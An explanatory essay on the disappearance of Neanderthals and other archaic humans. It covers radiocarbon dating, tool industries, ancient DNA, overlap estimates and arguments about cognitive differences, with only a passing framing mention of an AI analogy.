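# How Homo sapiens replaced Neanderthals and other archaic humans, and what it implies for AI

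## Who the archaic humans were and how their past is read

*Homo sapiens* is the only human species alive today, but about 60 ka (thousand years ago) there were others. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia, Denisovans lived further east, and at least one small-bodied species probably still lived on the islands of Southeast Asia. Some tens of thousands of years later, all of them had disappeared. Archaeologists and geneticists still disagree about why. Some people who work on artificial intelligence see these disappearances as a precedent for what could happen to humans once more capable machines exist.

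Here, "modern humans" means *Homo sapiens*, including its early fossil members, and "archaic hominins" means the other human species and populations. "Replacement" means that one population disappeared from a region and another succeeded it, whatever the cause.

### The human family around 60 ka

Modern humans appeared in Africa roughly 300,000 years ago. They share an ancestor with Neanderthals and Denisovans that lived in Africa about 600,000 years ago, according to The New York Times (2025). The ancestors of Neanderthals and Denisovans then left Africa and split from each other about 400,000 years ago, so the two groups were more closely related to each other than to modern humans. The dates of both splits are uncertain, with published estimates ranging from 500,000 to 700,000 years ago for the first and from 350,000 to 450,000 years ago for the second.

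Neanderthals ranged from western Europe to the Altai Mountains of southern Siberia and disappeared around 40 ka. Their genomes point to a breeding population of only a few thousand, which included distinct regional groups. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains* (Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who lived about 110 ka and belonged to an eastern branch. Neanderthals of western descent seem to have taken that branch's place in the Altai by about 70 ka, which suggests that one human population could replace another without modern humans being involved.

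Denisovans were first identified from their DNA. In 2010 Svante Pääbo's team sequenced DNA from a finger bone found in Denisova Cave, in the Altai, and it matched neither Neanderthals nor modern humans, as *Svante Pääbo, reader of the Neanderthal genome* recounts. Researchers have identified only a handful of other Denisovan skeletal remains since. *A high-coverage genome from a 200,000-year-old Denisovan* (2025) traces DNA in living people to at least three distinct Denisovan groups, which suggests that Denisovans lived across a wide area and had a long history of separation.

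*Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. Its bones from Liang Bua cave date to between about 100 and 60 ka, according to *Early evolution of small body size in Homo floresiensis*. Its brain measured 380 to 430 cubic centimetres, under a third of the modern average. Sceptics argued that the best skeleton belonged to a sick modern human, and *Homo floresiensis Contextualized* lists their diagnoses, including microcephaly and Laron syndrome. That view is now hard to defend, because excavators have since found a jaw fragment and teeth of a similarly small hominin elsewhere on the island, in deposits about 700,000 years old, from before *Homo sapiens* existed.

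*Homo luzonensis*, from Callao Cave in the northern Philippines, is known only from some teeth and a few small bones. *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader's Cave)* gives their age as about 67 ka, but a later dating puts them at about 134 ka, so it is unclear whether the species was still alive at 60 ka. Nobody can estimate even roughly how many people there were of either island species, or how many Denisovans.

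The list is surely incomplete. Stone tools found on Sulawesi are more than a million years old, but no bones of their makers have been found. In July 2026, Live Science's *Scientists discover 2 new 'ghost' lineages that contributed DNA to modern humans* described two more extinct populations that geneticists know only from traces in living people's genomes.

### Radiocarbon dating

Living things take in carbon, and a tiny share of it is carbon-14, a radioactive form that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. They stop taking it in when they die. The carbon-14 in their remains then halves about every 5,700 years, so the amount left gives the time since death. Laboratories count the surviving atoms with a particle accelerator, then correct the result against a calibration curve, because the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere has varied. The current curve reaches back 55,000 years, but *Bone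 need not remain an elephant in the room for radiocarbon dating* (Herrando-Pérez, 2021) puts the practical limit at eight half-lives, or about 48,000 years, when one carbon-14 atom in 256 remains.

Neanderthals disappeared close to that limit, where a trace of recent carbon can make a sample look much too young. A 45,000-year-old bone retains about 0.43 per cent of its original carbon-14. If groundwater or soil has replaced 1 per cent of its carbon atoms with modern ones, the bone holds about 1.43 per cent, which is 3.3 times too much. Each doubling of carbon-14 lowers the measured age by one half-life, so the bone looks about 1.7 half-lives too young, or roughly 35,000 years old.

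The error grows with the sample's age. In The Scientist's *When the Neanderthals Disappeared*, the radiocarbon specialist Thomas Higham put it at 7,000 years for a 40,000-year-old sample with the same one per cent of modern carbon, and Herrando-Pérez gives 15,000 years for a 55,000-year-old one. One per cent of very old carbon, by comparison, adds only about eighty years. Nearly all serious errors therefore make samples look too young, and uncorrected dates make Neanderthals seem to have survived later than they did. Higham (2011), in *European Middle and Upper Palaeolithic radiocarbon dates*, estimated that as many as 70 per cent of the oldest dates in the literature may be too young.

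Laboratories can reduce contamination by purifying the bone sample more thoroughly before dating it. Most extract gelatin from collagen, the main protein in bone, and some stop there. Ultrafiltration then keeps only the large molecules, on the assumption that the small ones include the contaminants. The most selective method isolates a single amino acid, hydroxyproline, which occurs almost nowhere except in collagen. Herrando-Pérez asked 132 specialists which treatment they would choose for a badly contaminated bone. Hydroxyproline was the most common choice, at 39 per cent, and fewer than 5 per cent chose gelatin extraction alone.

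How a bone is dated can change the history drawn from it. Neanderthal bones from Vindija Cave in Croatia were once dated to around 28,000 years ago, according to Chemistry World's *Neanderthal rethink follows new analysis of old bones*, so they seemed to belong to a late group that could have met modern humans. When a University of Oxford team dated the hydroxyproline in three of the bones, every result was over 40,000 years.

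### Stone tools as a sign of who was there

Human bones are rare at sites of this age but stone tools are common, so archaeologists use the tools as a rough sign of who lived at a site. They sort them into industries, or recurring styles of toolmaking. In Europe, they usually attribute the Mousterian, an industry based mostly on flakes, to Neanderthals. They attribute the Aurignacian, which includes blades and small bladelets, to modern humans.

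This works less well in southwest Asia, where both populations made Mousterian tools. No Neanderthal skeleton has been found south of Jerusalem, so when similar stone points turn up in Jordan or Arabia, nobody can tell who made them.

Even in Europe, archaeologists have long disputed who made the Châtelperronian, an industry of the transition period that includes bone tools and personal ornaments. At the Grotte du Renne in France, excavators found it in the same levels as Neanderthal remains. Neanderthals probably made the ornaments if the two belong together, but the ornaments may have come from modern humans if the levels mixed. In one radiocarbon study, more than a third of the dates did not fit the expected ages, which the researchers took as a sign that the levels had been seriously disturbed.

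*The Reality of Neandertal Symbolic Behavior at the Grotte du Renne* uses a count of stone tools to argue against disturbance. If the ground had been disturbed, some of the later, Aurignacian-type bladelets should have ended up in the Châtelperronian levels. None of the 287 bladelets of one distinctive type or the 2,800 plain ones had moved. Faulty dates are therefore a more likely explanation than disturbed ground. The count is weaker evidence about who made the ornaments, because a level can take centuries to build up and objects found together may have had different owners.

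On Sulawesi, there is less evidence to support this inference. Burhan, Hakim and colleagues (2025), in *A near-continuous archaeological record of Pleistocene human occupation at Leang Bulu Bettue*, describe a cave where a different toolkit, accompanied by art, had replaced simple cobble and flake tools by about 40 ka. They suggest that modern humans may have replaced an archaic population. But people also change their tools without being replaced, and no bones of whoever made the older tools have yet been found on the island. Burhan and colleagues also follow earlier work in attributing a painting at least 51,200 years old to modern humans, partly because of its sophistication, so this attribution cannot be used as evidence that only modern humans could paint.

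### What ancient DNA adds

Mitochondrial DNA lies outside the cell nucleus and passes from mother to child. Each cell holds many copies, so it is often the easiest DNA to recover from old bone, but it traces only the maternal line. The Y chromosome traces the line from father to son. The rest of the nuclear DNA comes from both parents and reshuffles in every generation, so one person's genome contains pieces from many ancestors.

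A bone fragment from Denisova Cave came from a girl who lived about 90,000 years ago. Her mitochondrial DNA was Neanderthal, and from that alone geneticists would have classed her as a Neanderthal. Her nuclear DNA showed that her father was a Denisovan.

Different kinds of DNA can also give different family trees. Massilani and colleagues estimate that the Altai man's Y chromosome and those of modern humans shared an ancestor about 395 ka, well after the two populations are thought to have separated. The usual explanation is that Neanderthals acquired this Y chromosome from early relatives of modern humans through introgression, the lasting entry of genes from one population into another by interbreeding. The same team found signs of mixing around 200 ka in the nuclear DNA, which fits with such contact.

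Genomes can also provide dates. An ancient genome has fewer mutations than a living person's because it stopped accumulating them at death, and the difference gives its age. Massilani and colleagues used this method to date the Altai man to between 99 and 120 ka, far too old for radiocarbon dating. Ancient DNA survives well in cold caves but badly in the tropics, so what researchers know of the two island species comes from bones, teeth and tools.

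### Effective population size

One genome is enough for a rough estimate of how large a population was. Everyone has two copies of each chromosome (apart from the sex chromosomes in men), one from each parent. In a small population the two copies tend to have a recent common ancestor, so mutations have had little time to make them differ. In a large population they have usually been separate for longer. For an idealised population of constant size, with random mating, the relation is

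H = 4 × Nₑ × μ

Here H is the share of positions at which the two copies differ, and μ is the mutation rate per position per generation. Nₑ is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one.

Massilani and colleagues report that the two copies of a Neanderthal woman's genome, from Denisova Cave, differ at about 1.7 in every 10,000 positions, compared with 6 to 8 for early modern humans. At a commonly used rate of 1.25 mutations per 100 million positions per generation, these figures imply an effective population size of about 3,400 for her population and 12,000 to 16,000 for early modern humans.

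These effective sizes differ from headcounts because real populations include children and old people, and some adults have large families while others have none. Effective size also depends more on the generations when a population was small than on those when it was large. A population that numbers 10,000 for nine generations and 100 for the tenth has an effective size of only about 900 over that period. The estimate also averages over a very long past, so it cannot give the number of Neanderthals alive at, say, 45 ka. *The genome of the relict earless monitor lizard, Lanthanotus borneensis* repeats a rule of thumb that real numbers tend to be ten times the effective size. That would mean some 34,000 Neanderthals, but the figure is little more than a guess at the order of magnitude.

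The evidence for local group size is the long stretches of identical DNA that a child inherits on both chromosome copies when its parents are related. These stretches make up 14 to 24 per cent of the four Neanderthal genomes that Massilani and colleagues compared, against 1 to 6 per cent in early modern humans. The team then modelled a metapopulation, a set of small groups linked by people moving between them, to find which group sizes would produce such stretches. The three Altai Neanderthals fitted groups of fewer than 50, while the Croatian Neanderthal and a 45,000-year-old modern human from Siberia fitted larger ones. The smallest groups in the sample therefore lived in Siberia, long before Neanderthals disappeared from Europe, and their size is not good evidence for the size of the groups that modern humans met in Europe.

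### Whether these were species

Whether Neanderthals, Denisovans and modern humans were separate species depends on how a species is defined. A familiar definition, associated with the biologist Ernst Mayr, puts populations in one species if they interbreed and have fertile offspring. On a strict reading, that makes all three a single species, since many living people carry DNA from each. Palaeontologists tend to go by anatomy instead, and Neanderthal skeletons are distinctive enough for many of them to keep the name *Homo neanderthalensis*. They can point out that zoologists count wolves and coyotes as two species even though they interbreed.

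Genetic distance gives no obvious cut-off between species. Massilani and colleagues found that the frequencies of genetic variants differed as much between eastern and western Neanderthals as they do between the most distinct human populations today, and biologists assign each pair to a single species. Denisovans still have no agreed formal name.

The species label matters most when describing how archaic humans disappeared. If they and Homo sapiens were populations of one species, a small population merging into a large one is an ordinary event, and "extinction" may be the wrong word for part of what happened.

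### Seven explanations

Modern humans may have been better at language, planning or invention. Perhaps they had larger social networks, which spread skills further and let groups in trouble get help from others. They may simply have outnumbered Neanderthals in the competition for food and land. They may have killed Neanderthals or brought diseases to which Neanderthals had no resistance. Neanderthals may have been too few and too inbred to last, even without modern humans nearby. Abrupt changes in climate, possibly made worse by a huge volcanic eruption near Naples about 40 ka, may have emptied regions that modern humans later filled. Or interbreeding may have absorbed the Neanderthals into a much larger population. Most researchers combine several of these explanations, and much of the debate is over how much each one explains.

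## When Neanderthals disappeared

Until about 2010, many archaeologists thought that Neanderthals had survived in southern Iberia until about 30 ka, some ten thousand years after they disappeared from most of Europe. Most now date their disappearance to about 40 ka, because laboratories have learned to remove more of the recent carbon that makes old bones look young. Meanwhile, excavators have found evidence that modern humans reached Europe earlier than expected. Both changes affect estimates of how long the two populations shared the continent and could have influenced each other's fate.

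### The end moves back to 40 ka

Higham, Douka and colleagues (2014) reported the largest dating project in *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance*. They built chronologies for 40 sites between Spain and Russia, using the stricter cleaning methods. For each site they used a Bayesian model, a statistical method that here combined the radiocarbon dates with what the excavators already knew about the order of the layers. The model rules out combinations of dates that make a lower layer younger than one above it. This narrows the possible dates and gives a probable range for the end of the Mousterian at each site. From all the sites together, the team concluded with 95 per cent probability that the Mousterian had ended across Europe by some point between 41,030 and 39,260 years ago, though it ended much earlier in some regions than in others.

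This date marks the end of a way of making tools. It would be too early for the last Neanderthals if they had moved on to another toolmaking tradition, such as the Châtelperronian. But Higham, Douka and colleagues found that the Châtelperronian ended at about the same time, so the date for the last Neanderthals changes little even if they made those tools.

A Neanderthal shoulder blade from Spy Cave in Belgium had given a radiocarbon age of 23,880 years, or about 28,000 after calibration. Devièse, Abrams and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating the timing of Neanderthal disappearance in Northwest Europe*, found cattle DNA in the bone, probably from cattle-bone glue used to preserve it. Purifying the bone's collagen does not remove such glue, because the glue is also collagen. The team dated the amino acid hydroxyproline from Neanderthal remains at Spy and two other Belgian sites, and concluded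 that some of the earlier Spy dates were up to 10,000 years too young. They now think Neanderthals disappeared from northwest Europe between 44,200 and 40,600 years ago.

The cleaner method is less precise. *Back to the future* (Talamo, Kromer and colleagues, 2023) lists a hydroxyproline date for a Neanderthal from Fonds-de-Forêt, one of the Belgian sites, with an error of 1,100 years either way. After calibration, this places the death between about 44,900 and 42,100 years ago. Ultrafiltered dates for modern humans in the same table have errors of 380 to 510 years. Researchers may therefore have to choose between a date that is more surely uncontaminated and one precise enough to show who came first.

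### Late survival in Iberia

Most claims that Neanderthals survived past 40 ka come from southern Iberia. The best known is from Gorham's Cave in Gibraltar. *Late survival of Neanderthals at the southernmost extreme of Europe* (Finlayson, Pacheco and colleagues, 2006) dated charcoal from a layer with Mousterian tools there to as late as about 28,000 radiocarbon years ago. Zafarraya, a cave in Andalusia, had given dates of around 30,000.

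Bone loses its collagen quickly in warm places, which makes these claims hard to check. Wood, Barroso-Ruíz and colleagues (2013), in *Radiocarbon dating casts doubt on the late chronology*, tested bones from eleven sites and found enough collagen at only two, Jarama VI in central Spain and Zafarraya. After ultrafiltration, bones from both gave dates at least 10,000 years older than the previous ones. The other nine sites could still be late, but their dates deserve little trust because the previous dates were wrong at both sites the team could check.

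The late dates for Neanderthals at Gibraltar also face a demographic objection. *Pego do Diabo (Loures, Portugal)*, a report on a Portuguese cave, places later Aurignacian people along the whole Iberian coast at around 36 ka. To last for thousands of years, a separate Neanderthal population would have needed at least several hundred people in contact with one another. Because hunter-gatherers live at low densities, that many people would have needed tens of thousands of square kilometres, and it is hard to see where they could have found that much land if modern humans already occupied the coast. *Streams as Entanglement of Nature and Culture*, a survey of Palaeolithic river systems, lists a series of critics of the Gibraltar dates and concludes that the dates' credibility is now unclear.

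A better case for late survival comes from Murcia, in southeastern Spain. In *Precise dating of the Middle-to-Upper Paleolithic transition in Murcia (Spain)*, Zilhão, Anesin and colleagues (2017) report on three sites they excavated within two kilometres of one another. At Cueva Antón, a layer they classify as Mousterian is at most 37,100 years old. At La Boja, the first Aurignacian is at least 36,500 years old. They conclude in favour of the "Ebro Frontier" model, in which Neanderthals survived south of the Ebro river for at least 3,000 years after disappearing from the rest of Europe, because the river basin was an ecological barrier that modern humans were slow to cross.

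These dates come from charcoal, so the loss of collagen is not a problem, and the laboratory used a harsh cleaning treatment on the samples from Cueva Antón. The link to Neanderthals is the weak point, because it depends on identifying the layer as Mousterian from its stone tools and then assuming that only Neanderthals made such tools in Europe. La Boja gives no direct support for late survival, since its Mousterian is more than 44,000 years old and lies under a fallen slab of roof, well below the Aurignacian. Other archaeologists have suggested that southern Iberia was uninhabited between the last Neanderthals and the first modern humans.

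Evidence from elsewhere in Spain suggests that Neanderthals disappeared earlier. At Los Casares, a cave in the interior, the only dated charcoal from the Mousterian layer is between 44,900 and 42,200 years old, according to *A context for the last Neandertals of interior Iberia*. Cortés-Sánchez, Jiménez-Espejo and colleagues (2019), in *An early Aurignacian arrival in southwestern Europe*, put modern humans at Bajondillo Cave, on the south coast, by 43,000 to 40,800 years ago. Modern humans would then have been well south of the Ebro long before 37,000 years ago, but critics replied that the tools at Bajondillo are not reliably Aurignacian. A small Neanderthal population may have survived in the south until 37,000 years ago, but the evidence for one surviving until 30,000 years ago is now very poor.

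### Bacho Kiro and Ranis

Estimates of when the overlap began have changed too. Stringer and Crété (2022), in *Mapping Interactions of Homo neanderthalensis and Homo sapiens*, recall that a few years earlier one could still argue that modern humans reached Europe with the Aurignacian, at about 41 ka. Archaeologists knew of older industries that mixed Mousterian features with later ones, but did not know who had made them. Most of the human bones at such sites are fragments that nobody can identify by eye.

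Proteins offered a way to find them, because collagen survives better than DNA and its composition differs between kinds of animal. A laboratory can cut the collagen from a splinter of bone into short pieces, measure their masses with a mass spectrometer and compare the pattern with those of known animals. This is quick enough to screen hundreds of splinters. The method can pick out a human bone among those of reindeer and bear, but it cannot yet distinguish a Neanderthal from a modern human, so the few human splinters then go to a DNA laboratory.

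Hublin, Sirakov and colleagues (2020), in *Initial Upper Palaeolithic Homo sapiens from Bacho Kiro Cave, Bulgaria*, used this method on a layer with early blade tools. They identified several human fragments by their proteins, and mitochondrial DNA showed that the fragments came from modern humans. A tooth from the cave also had a modern shape. Talamo and colleagues give direct dates for four of the human fossils. The oldest is between 45,900 and 44,400 years old, and the youngest is between 43,900 and 42,600.

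The second site, Ilsenhöhle, is a collapsed cave at Ranis in Germany. Excavators in the 1930s found long leaf-shaped points there. The points belong to the Lincombian–Ranisian–Jerzmanowician (LRJ), an industry known from Britain to Poland. Some archaeologists attributed it to Neanderthals and others to modern humans. In 2016 a new team reopened the main trench and dug beneath a rock 1.7 metres thick that had stopped the first excavators (Mylopotamitaki, Weiss and colleagues, 2024, *Homo sapiens reached the higher latitudes of Europe by 45,000 years ago*).

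*The ecology, subsistence and diet of ~45,000-year-old Homo sapiens at Ilsenhöhle* reports that the new excavation produced 1,754 bones. The team identified 1,218 by shape and screened the other 536 by their proteins. Four of the bones were human, and nine more human bones were in the boxes from the 1930s. Mylopotamitaki and colleagues tested eleven of the thirteen for mitochondrial DNA, and all eleven had the modern human type. The two layers they link to the LRJ are between 47,500 and 43,300 years old.

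The new trench contained none of the distinctive points, so the link between the bones and the industry depends on matching the new layers to the old ones. The radiocarbon dates agree, and most of the tools in both collections are made of the same Baltic flint. One bone from the new trench also has the same mitochondrial DNA as four from the old boxes, over the stretches the team could compare, so all five came from one person or from maternal relatives. Mitochondrial DNA alone could mislead, as it would have for the girl from Denisova Cave, but researchers have since sequenced nuclear genomes from Ranis, and these are also modern human.

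Neanderthals were still living further west. Fonds-de-Forêt is only about 400 kilometres from Ranis, and the date range of its Neanderthal overlaps with that of the upper LRJ layer. But each range spans about three thousand years, so the two groups could have lived many generations apart.

### Who made the Châtelperronian

The finds at Ranis showed who made one disputed industry at one site. It is harder to tell who made the Châtelperronian of France and northern Spain, and the answer has a greater effect on estimates of the overlap between Neanderthals and modern humans. If Neanderthals made it, they were still widespread in France until about 40 ka. If modern humans made it, they arrived there at about 45 to 44 ka, and much of the evidence attributed to late Neanderthals in the region was left by modern humans.

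The case that Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian stone industry used to rest on two sites. One was La Roche-à-Pierrot at Saint-Césaire, in western France, where excavators found part of a Neanderthal skeleton in 1979 in a layer they called Châtelperronian. *No Reliable Evidence for a Neanderthal-Châtelperronian Association at La Roche-à-Pierrot, Saint-Césaire* (Gravina, Bachellerie and colleagues, 2018) re-examined the 4,555 larger stone pieces from the best-preserved part of that layer. Of the pieces the team could assign to an industry, 94 per cent were of older, Mousterian kinds and only 88 were Châtelperronian. The two kinds were mixed through the full thickness of the layer.

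The team also tried to fit broken pieces back together. If people had made the tools on the spot and the ground had stayed still, many of the matching halves should have been there. The team checked nearly 700,000 possible pairings among 1,441 fragments and found 29 joins. This suggests that the slope had moved considerably and that the skeleton could belong with either set of tools, though by numbers alone the Mousterian is the better guess.

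Newer excavations have made the site more interesting but have not settled who lived there. Bachellerie, Gravina and colleagues (2025), in *Châtelperronian cultural diversity at its western limits*, found at least 30 pierced periwinkle shells close to the Châtelperronian tools, and a statistical test linked the shells to those tools and not to the Mousterian ones. They also redated the layer to between 48,400 and 41,600 years ago, using a model that combines radiocarbon with luminescence, which measures how long ago mineral grains were last exposed to light. The shells are older than radiocarbon can measure, so people probably collected them as fossils from a coast that was then about 130 kilometres away.

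Nobody had found shell beads with Châtelperronian tools before. Archaeologists have found similar beads at sites of about the same age in Italy, Greece and the eastern Mediterranean, and often attribute them to modern humans. Bachellerie and colleagues leave open whether modern humans made the beads or Neanderthals took up the idea after meeting them.

That leaves the Grotte du Renne as the only site with human remains in several Châtelperronian layers. Gicqueau, Schuh and colleagues (2023), in *Anatomically modern human in the Châtelperronian hominin collection*, count 64 human pieces there, of which researchers have assigned 38 to Neanderthals by their anatomy or DNA. But one newborn's hip bone was close in shape to those of 32 recent newborns and clearly different from those of two Neanderthal newborns, so the team thinks it belonged to an early modern human. Two Neanderthals are a very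 small sample, though, and the bone has no DNA result or date of its own, partly because it is so thin.

The baby's bone could have slipped down from the Aurignacian layer above. Or modern humans could have made the tools, and the Neanderthal bones could have worked their way up from the Mousterian layer below. Gicqueau and colleagues think this second explanation is unlikely, because the Mousterian layer holds only six Neanderthal pieces, and because a Neanderthal skull fragment from the Châtelperronian has been directly dated to 42,300 to 40,700 years ago, which is younger than the cave's Mousterian. They also doubt that both sets of bones moved, since that would have churned up the stone tools. If nothing moved, Neanderthals and modern humans either lived in the cave together or used it in turn, making the same kinds of tools.

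The dated skull fragment is the strongest evidence in the dispute. It shows that a Neanderthal died at or near the cave during the Châtelperronian period, so Neanderthals probably made at least some of the Châtelperronian artifacts there. A direct date or DNA from the baby's hip bone would help most in determining whether they were the only makers.

### How long the two overlapped

Higham, Douka and colleagues estimated that modern humans and Neanderthals overlapped in Europe for 2,600 to 5,400 years. They dated the arrival of modern humans from the Uluzzian, an Italian tool industry that they attributed to modern humans. That attribution depends on a few human remains whose original position in the ground other archaeologists dispute. Ranis and Bacho Kiro now give a firmer and earlier arrival date. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* puts the overlap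 at 5,000 years or more, and Live Science's *Did we kill the Neanderthals?* gives 7,000 as a possible upper figure. About 5,000 to 7,000 years is a fair reading of the current evidence for Europe as a whole. The overlap would be much longer if a child's tooth from Grotte Mandrin, in southern France, does show that modern humans were there at 54 ka.

But two populations could share a continent for thousands of years without meeting, so Djakovic, Key and Soressi (2022) looked at a single region, France and northern Spain, in *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap between Homo sapiens and Neandertals prior to their disappearance from France and northern Spain*. They collected 66 radiocarbon dates made with modern methods and recalibrated them on the current curve. Of these, 28 were for the Châtelperronian, which they attributed to Neanderthals, and 28 were for the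 Protoaurignacian, an early form of the Aurignacian that they attributed to modern humans. The other ten came directly from Neanderthal bones.

Archaeologists will almost certainly never find the last Neanderthal in a region, so the youngest known find is always too old to mark the true end. Optimal linear estimation, a method that biologists have used to work out when the dodo died out, tries to fill this gap from the spacing of the latest finds. If they are close together and then stop, the true end probably came soon afterwards. If they are far apart, it may have come much later. The estimate is a weighted sum of the k latest dates:

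T = a₁T₁ + a₂T₂ + … + aₖTₖ

Here T₁ is the youngest find, T₂ the next youngest and so on, and the weights a₁ to aₖ add up to one. The weights come from a mathematical result that the most extreme values in a large set tend to follow the same family of patterns, whatever the rest of the set looks like. Some of the weights are negative, which lets the estimate be later than the youngest find. For example, with two finds at 41,000 and 41,400 years ago and invented weights of 1.5 and −0.5, the estimated end would be 40,800 years ago. The same method can estimate a first appearance from the oldest finds.

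Djakovic, Key and Soressi estimated that modern humans first appeared in the region between 42,653 and 42,269 years ago. They used Neanderthal bones to estimate that Neanderthals disappeared between 40,870 and 40,457 years ago, and they estimated that the Châtelperronian ended between 39,894 and 39,798 years ago. The shortest overlap based on these estimates is about 1,400 years, from the latest arrival date to the earliest disappearance date. The longest is about 2,900 years, from the earliest arrival date to the latest date for the end of the Châtelperronian.

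These figures are less exact than they look. The range for the end of the Châtelperronian is less than a century wide, while a single good radiocarbon date from this period is uncertain by several hundred years. The estimates also depend on the choice of model. At the Grotte du Renne, two teams using much the same dates put the change from Châtelperronian to Aurignacian at 41,000 and 39,500 years ago, a difference as large as the shortest estimate of the overlap. The length of the overlap also depends on who made the Châtelperronian tools. Djakovic, Key and Soressi put the start of the Châtelperronian between 45,343 and 44,248 years ago. If modern humans made the tools, they arrived then, and their overlap with the last dated Neanderthal bones grows to about 3,400 to 4,900 years.

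Nobody has yet shown that Neanderthals and modern humans lived at one site at the same time. Higham told Live Science that in some places modern humans seem to have arrived after the Neanderthals had gone. Even finding both in one layer would not prove that they overlapped. The layer with the human bones at Bacho Kiro is only 5 to 8 centimetres thick, yet Talamo and colleagues think it contains two or three occupations, about a thousand years apart, that the excavators could not distinguish in the ground.

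## The case for a cognitive advantage

The oldest explanation for the disappearance of the Neanderthals is that modern humans were cleverer. Its careful supporters claim more narrowly that modern humans inherited mental abilities that Neanderthals lacked, and that these abilities decided which population survived. If they are right, a Neanderthal baby raised by modern humans, with the same teachers and tools as the other children, would have grown up unable to do some things the others could. If the baby could have learned to do them all, modern humans were ahead only in what they knew or in how many people they could learn from, which is a different explanation.

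### Working memory, cognitive fluidity and language

The archaeologist Thomas Wynn and the psychologist Frederick Coolidge base their version on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it while ignoring distractions. They acknowledge that Neanderthals were very good at shaping a stone core so that one blow removes a flake of the right form, which takes years of practice. They compare this skill with a blacksmith's, which depends on thoroughly learned routines. But they think Neanderthals were worse at unfamiliar problems, where a person has to keep several possibilities in mind and compare them.

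Their evidence consists of things that seem to require such thinking and that archaeologists associate only with modern humans. The maker of a snare has to plan for it to catch an animal while the hunter is away. About 40,000 years ago, someone at Hohlenstein-Stadel in Germany carved an ivory figure with a human body and a lion's head, which required imagining a creature that did not exist. Wynn and Coolidge suggest that a genetic change gave modern humans slightly more working memory. In *The false dichotomy* (2016), they and Karenleigh Overmann object to the assumption that anyone who sees a cognitive difference must think Neanderthals inferior. The two populations' minds, like their skulls, could have differed in ways that natural selection acted on.

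In *The Prehistory of the Mind* (1996), the archaeologist Steven Mithen argued that Neanderthals had separate kinds of intelligence for making tools, understanding animals and dealing with one another, and could not easily combine them. This would explain why Neanderthals, who knew a lot about both stone and prey, seldom designed weapons for particular animals and made few ornaments to show strangers who they were. Modern humans, he argued, had "cognitive fluidity", which let them use knowledge from one area in another. Some researchers think language made this possible.

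The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a mutation about 50,000 years ago gave modern humans fully modern language. Before then, he argued, they had modern skeletons but behaved much like Neanderthals. The idea is appealing because it explains why modern humans had existed for some 250,000 years before they replaced anyone in Europe.

Klein's date of 50,000 years ago is a problem, however, because every living population has language and some of them began to separate long before then. *Musical capacity was present in Homo sapiens 135 thousand years ago* argues in the same way that the capacities behind music, and probably language, are at least 135,000 years old. A mutation 50,000 years ago would have had to spread through interbreeding to every population that had already split off, and geneticists have not found one that did. People in southern Africa were also engraving ochre and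 making shell beads more than 70,000 years ago. Any inherited advantage was therefore probably older than Klein thought, or built up gradually.

### Brain size and shape

Brains do not fossilise, but the inside of the braincase records their approximate size and outline. A cast of this space, called an endocast, also shows some of the folds and blood vessels on the brain's surface, but not how the brain's cells were connected. *From fossils to mind* (De Sousa, Beaudet and colleagues, 2023) reviews what researchers have learned from endocasts. Neanderthals and modern humans had brains of similar volume, but Neanderthal braincases were longer and lower, and only present-day humans have the fully rounded, "globular" shape.

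Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz traced this change in 2018 with endocasts of 20 fossil modern humans. The oldest, from about 300 ka, already had large brains but long braincases. Braincase shape reached the present-day range only between about 100 and 35 ka. This fits the idea that modern minds developed late, shortly before or during the spread out of Africa. But a rounder braincase need not mean a reorganised brain. Christoph Zollikofer and colleagues argued in 2022 that the change in adult skulls came mainly from smaller faces.

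Kochiyama, Ogihara and colleagues (2018), in *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy*, tried to estimate the sizes of different parts of the brain in Neanderthals and early modern humans. They averaged brain scans of 1,185 living people and used a computer to stretch the average brain to fit the braincases of four Neanderthals and four early modern humans. Total brain volume did not differ significantly between the groups, but the cerebellum, at the back and bottom of the brain, was smaller relative to the cerebrum above it in Neanderthals, with a mean ratio of 0.127 against 0.135 in the early modern humans. The team also showed that living people with a relatively larger cerebellum tend to do slightly better on tests of attention, language and working memory, the abilities Wynn and Coolidge have in mind.

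With only four skulls in each group, a single skull can strongly affect the comparison. Based on the volumes that Kochiyama and colleagues report, Amud 1, a Neanderthal from Israel, had the highest ratio of all eight, at 0.140. Cro-Magnon 1, a modern human from France, had a lower ratio than one of the French Neanderthals. The link between cerebellum size and test scores is also weak. The strongest correlation, for attention and inhibition, works out to about 0.13, so cerebellum size accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in those scores.

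*Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered* (Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) compares the reported differences with those between living people. The team applied the same kind of mapping to scans from the United States and China. In 9 of 13 brain regions, the average difference between these two groups was larger than the one reported between Neanderthals and modern humans of their time. Hardly anyone thinks that such differences between living populations matter for evolution. The team also calculated that the Neanderthal differences would predict a gap in mental ability of at most 0.14 standard deviations, or about two IQ points. With a gap that size, a person picked at random from the higher-scoring group would do better than one picked from the other group about 54 times in 100.

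These results weaken the argument from skull shape, but they do not show that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* had equal cognitive abilities. Brain volumes predict test scores poorly even among living people, so a calculation based on volumes will give a small cognitive gap almost regardless of how large the real one was. Skulls also cannot reveal whether two brains of identical volume were wired differently. Schoenemann told Cottier (2026, *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers*) that the method is far from perfect but may be the best available unless somebody finds a preserved Neanderthal brain.

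Another argument from skulls concerns the eyes. In 2013 Eiluned Pearce, Chris Stringer and Robin Dunbar compared the skulls of 32 modern humans and 13 Neanderthals, and found larger eye sockets in the Neanderthals they could measure. According to the Royal Society's *Neanderthal brains focussed on vision and movement*, they inferred that Neanderthals had larger eyes and used more of their brains for vision and for controlling their bodies. Since the two groups' brains were about the same size, this would have left Neanderthals less for the thinking that holds large social groups together.

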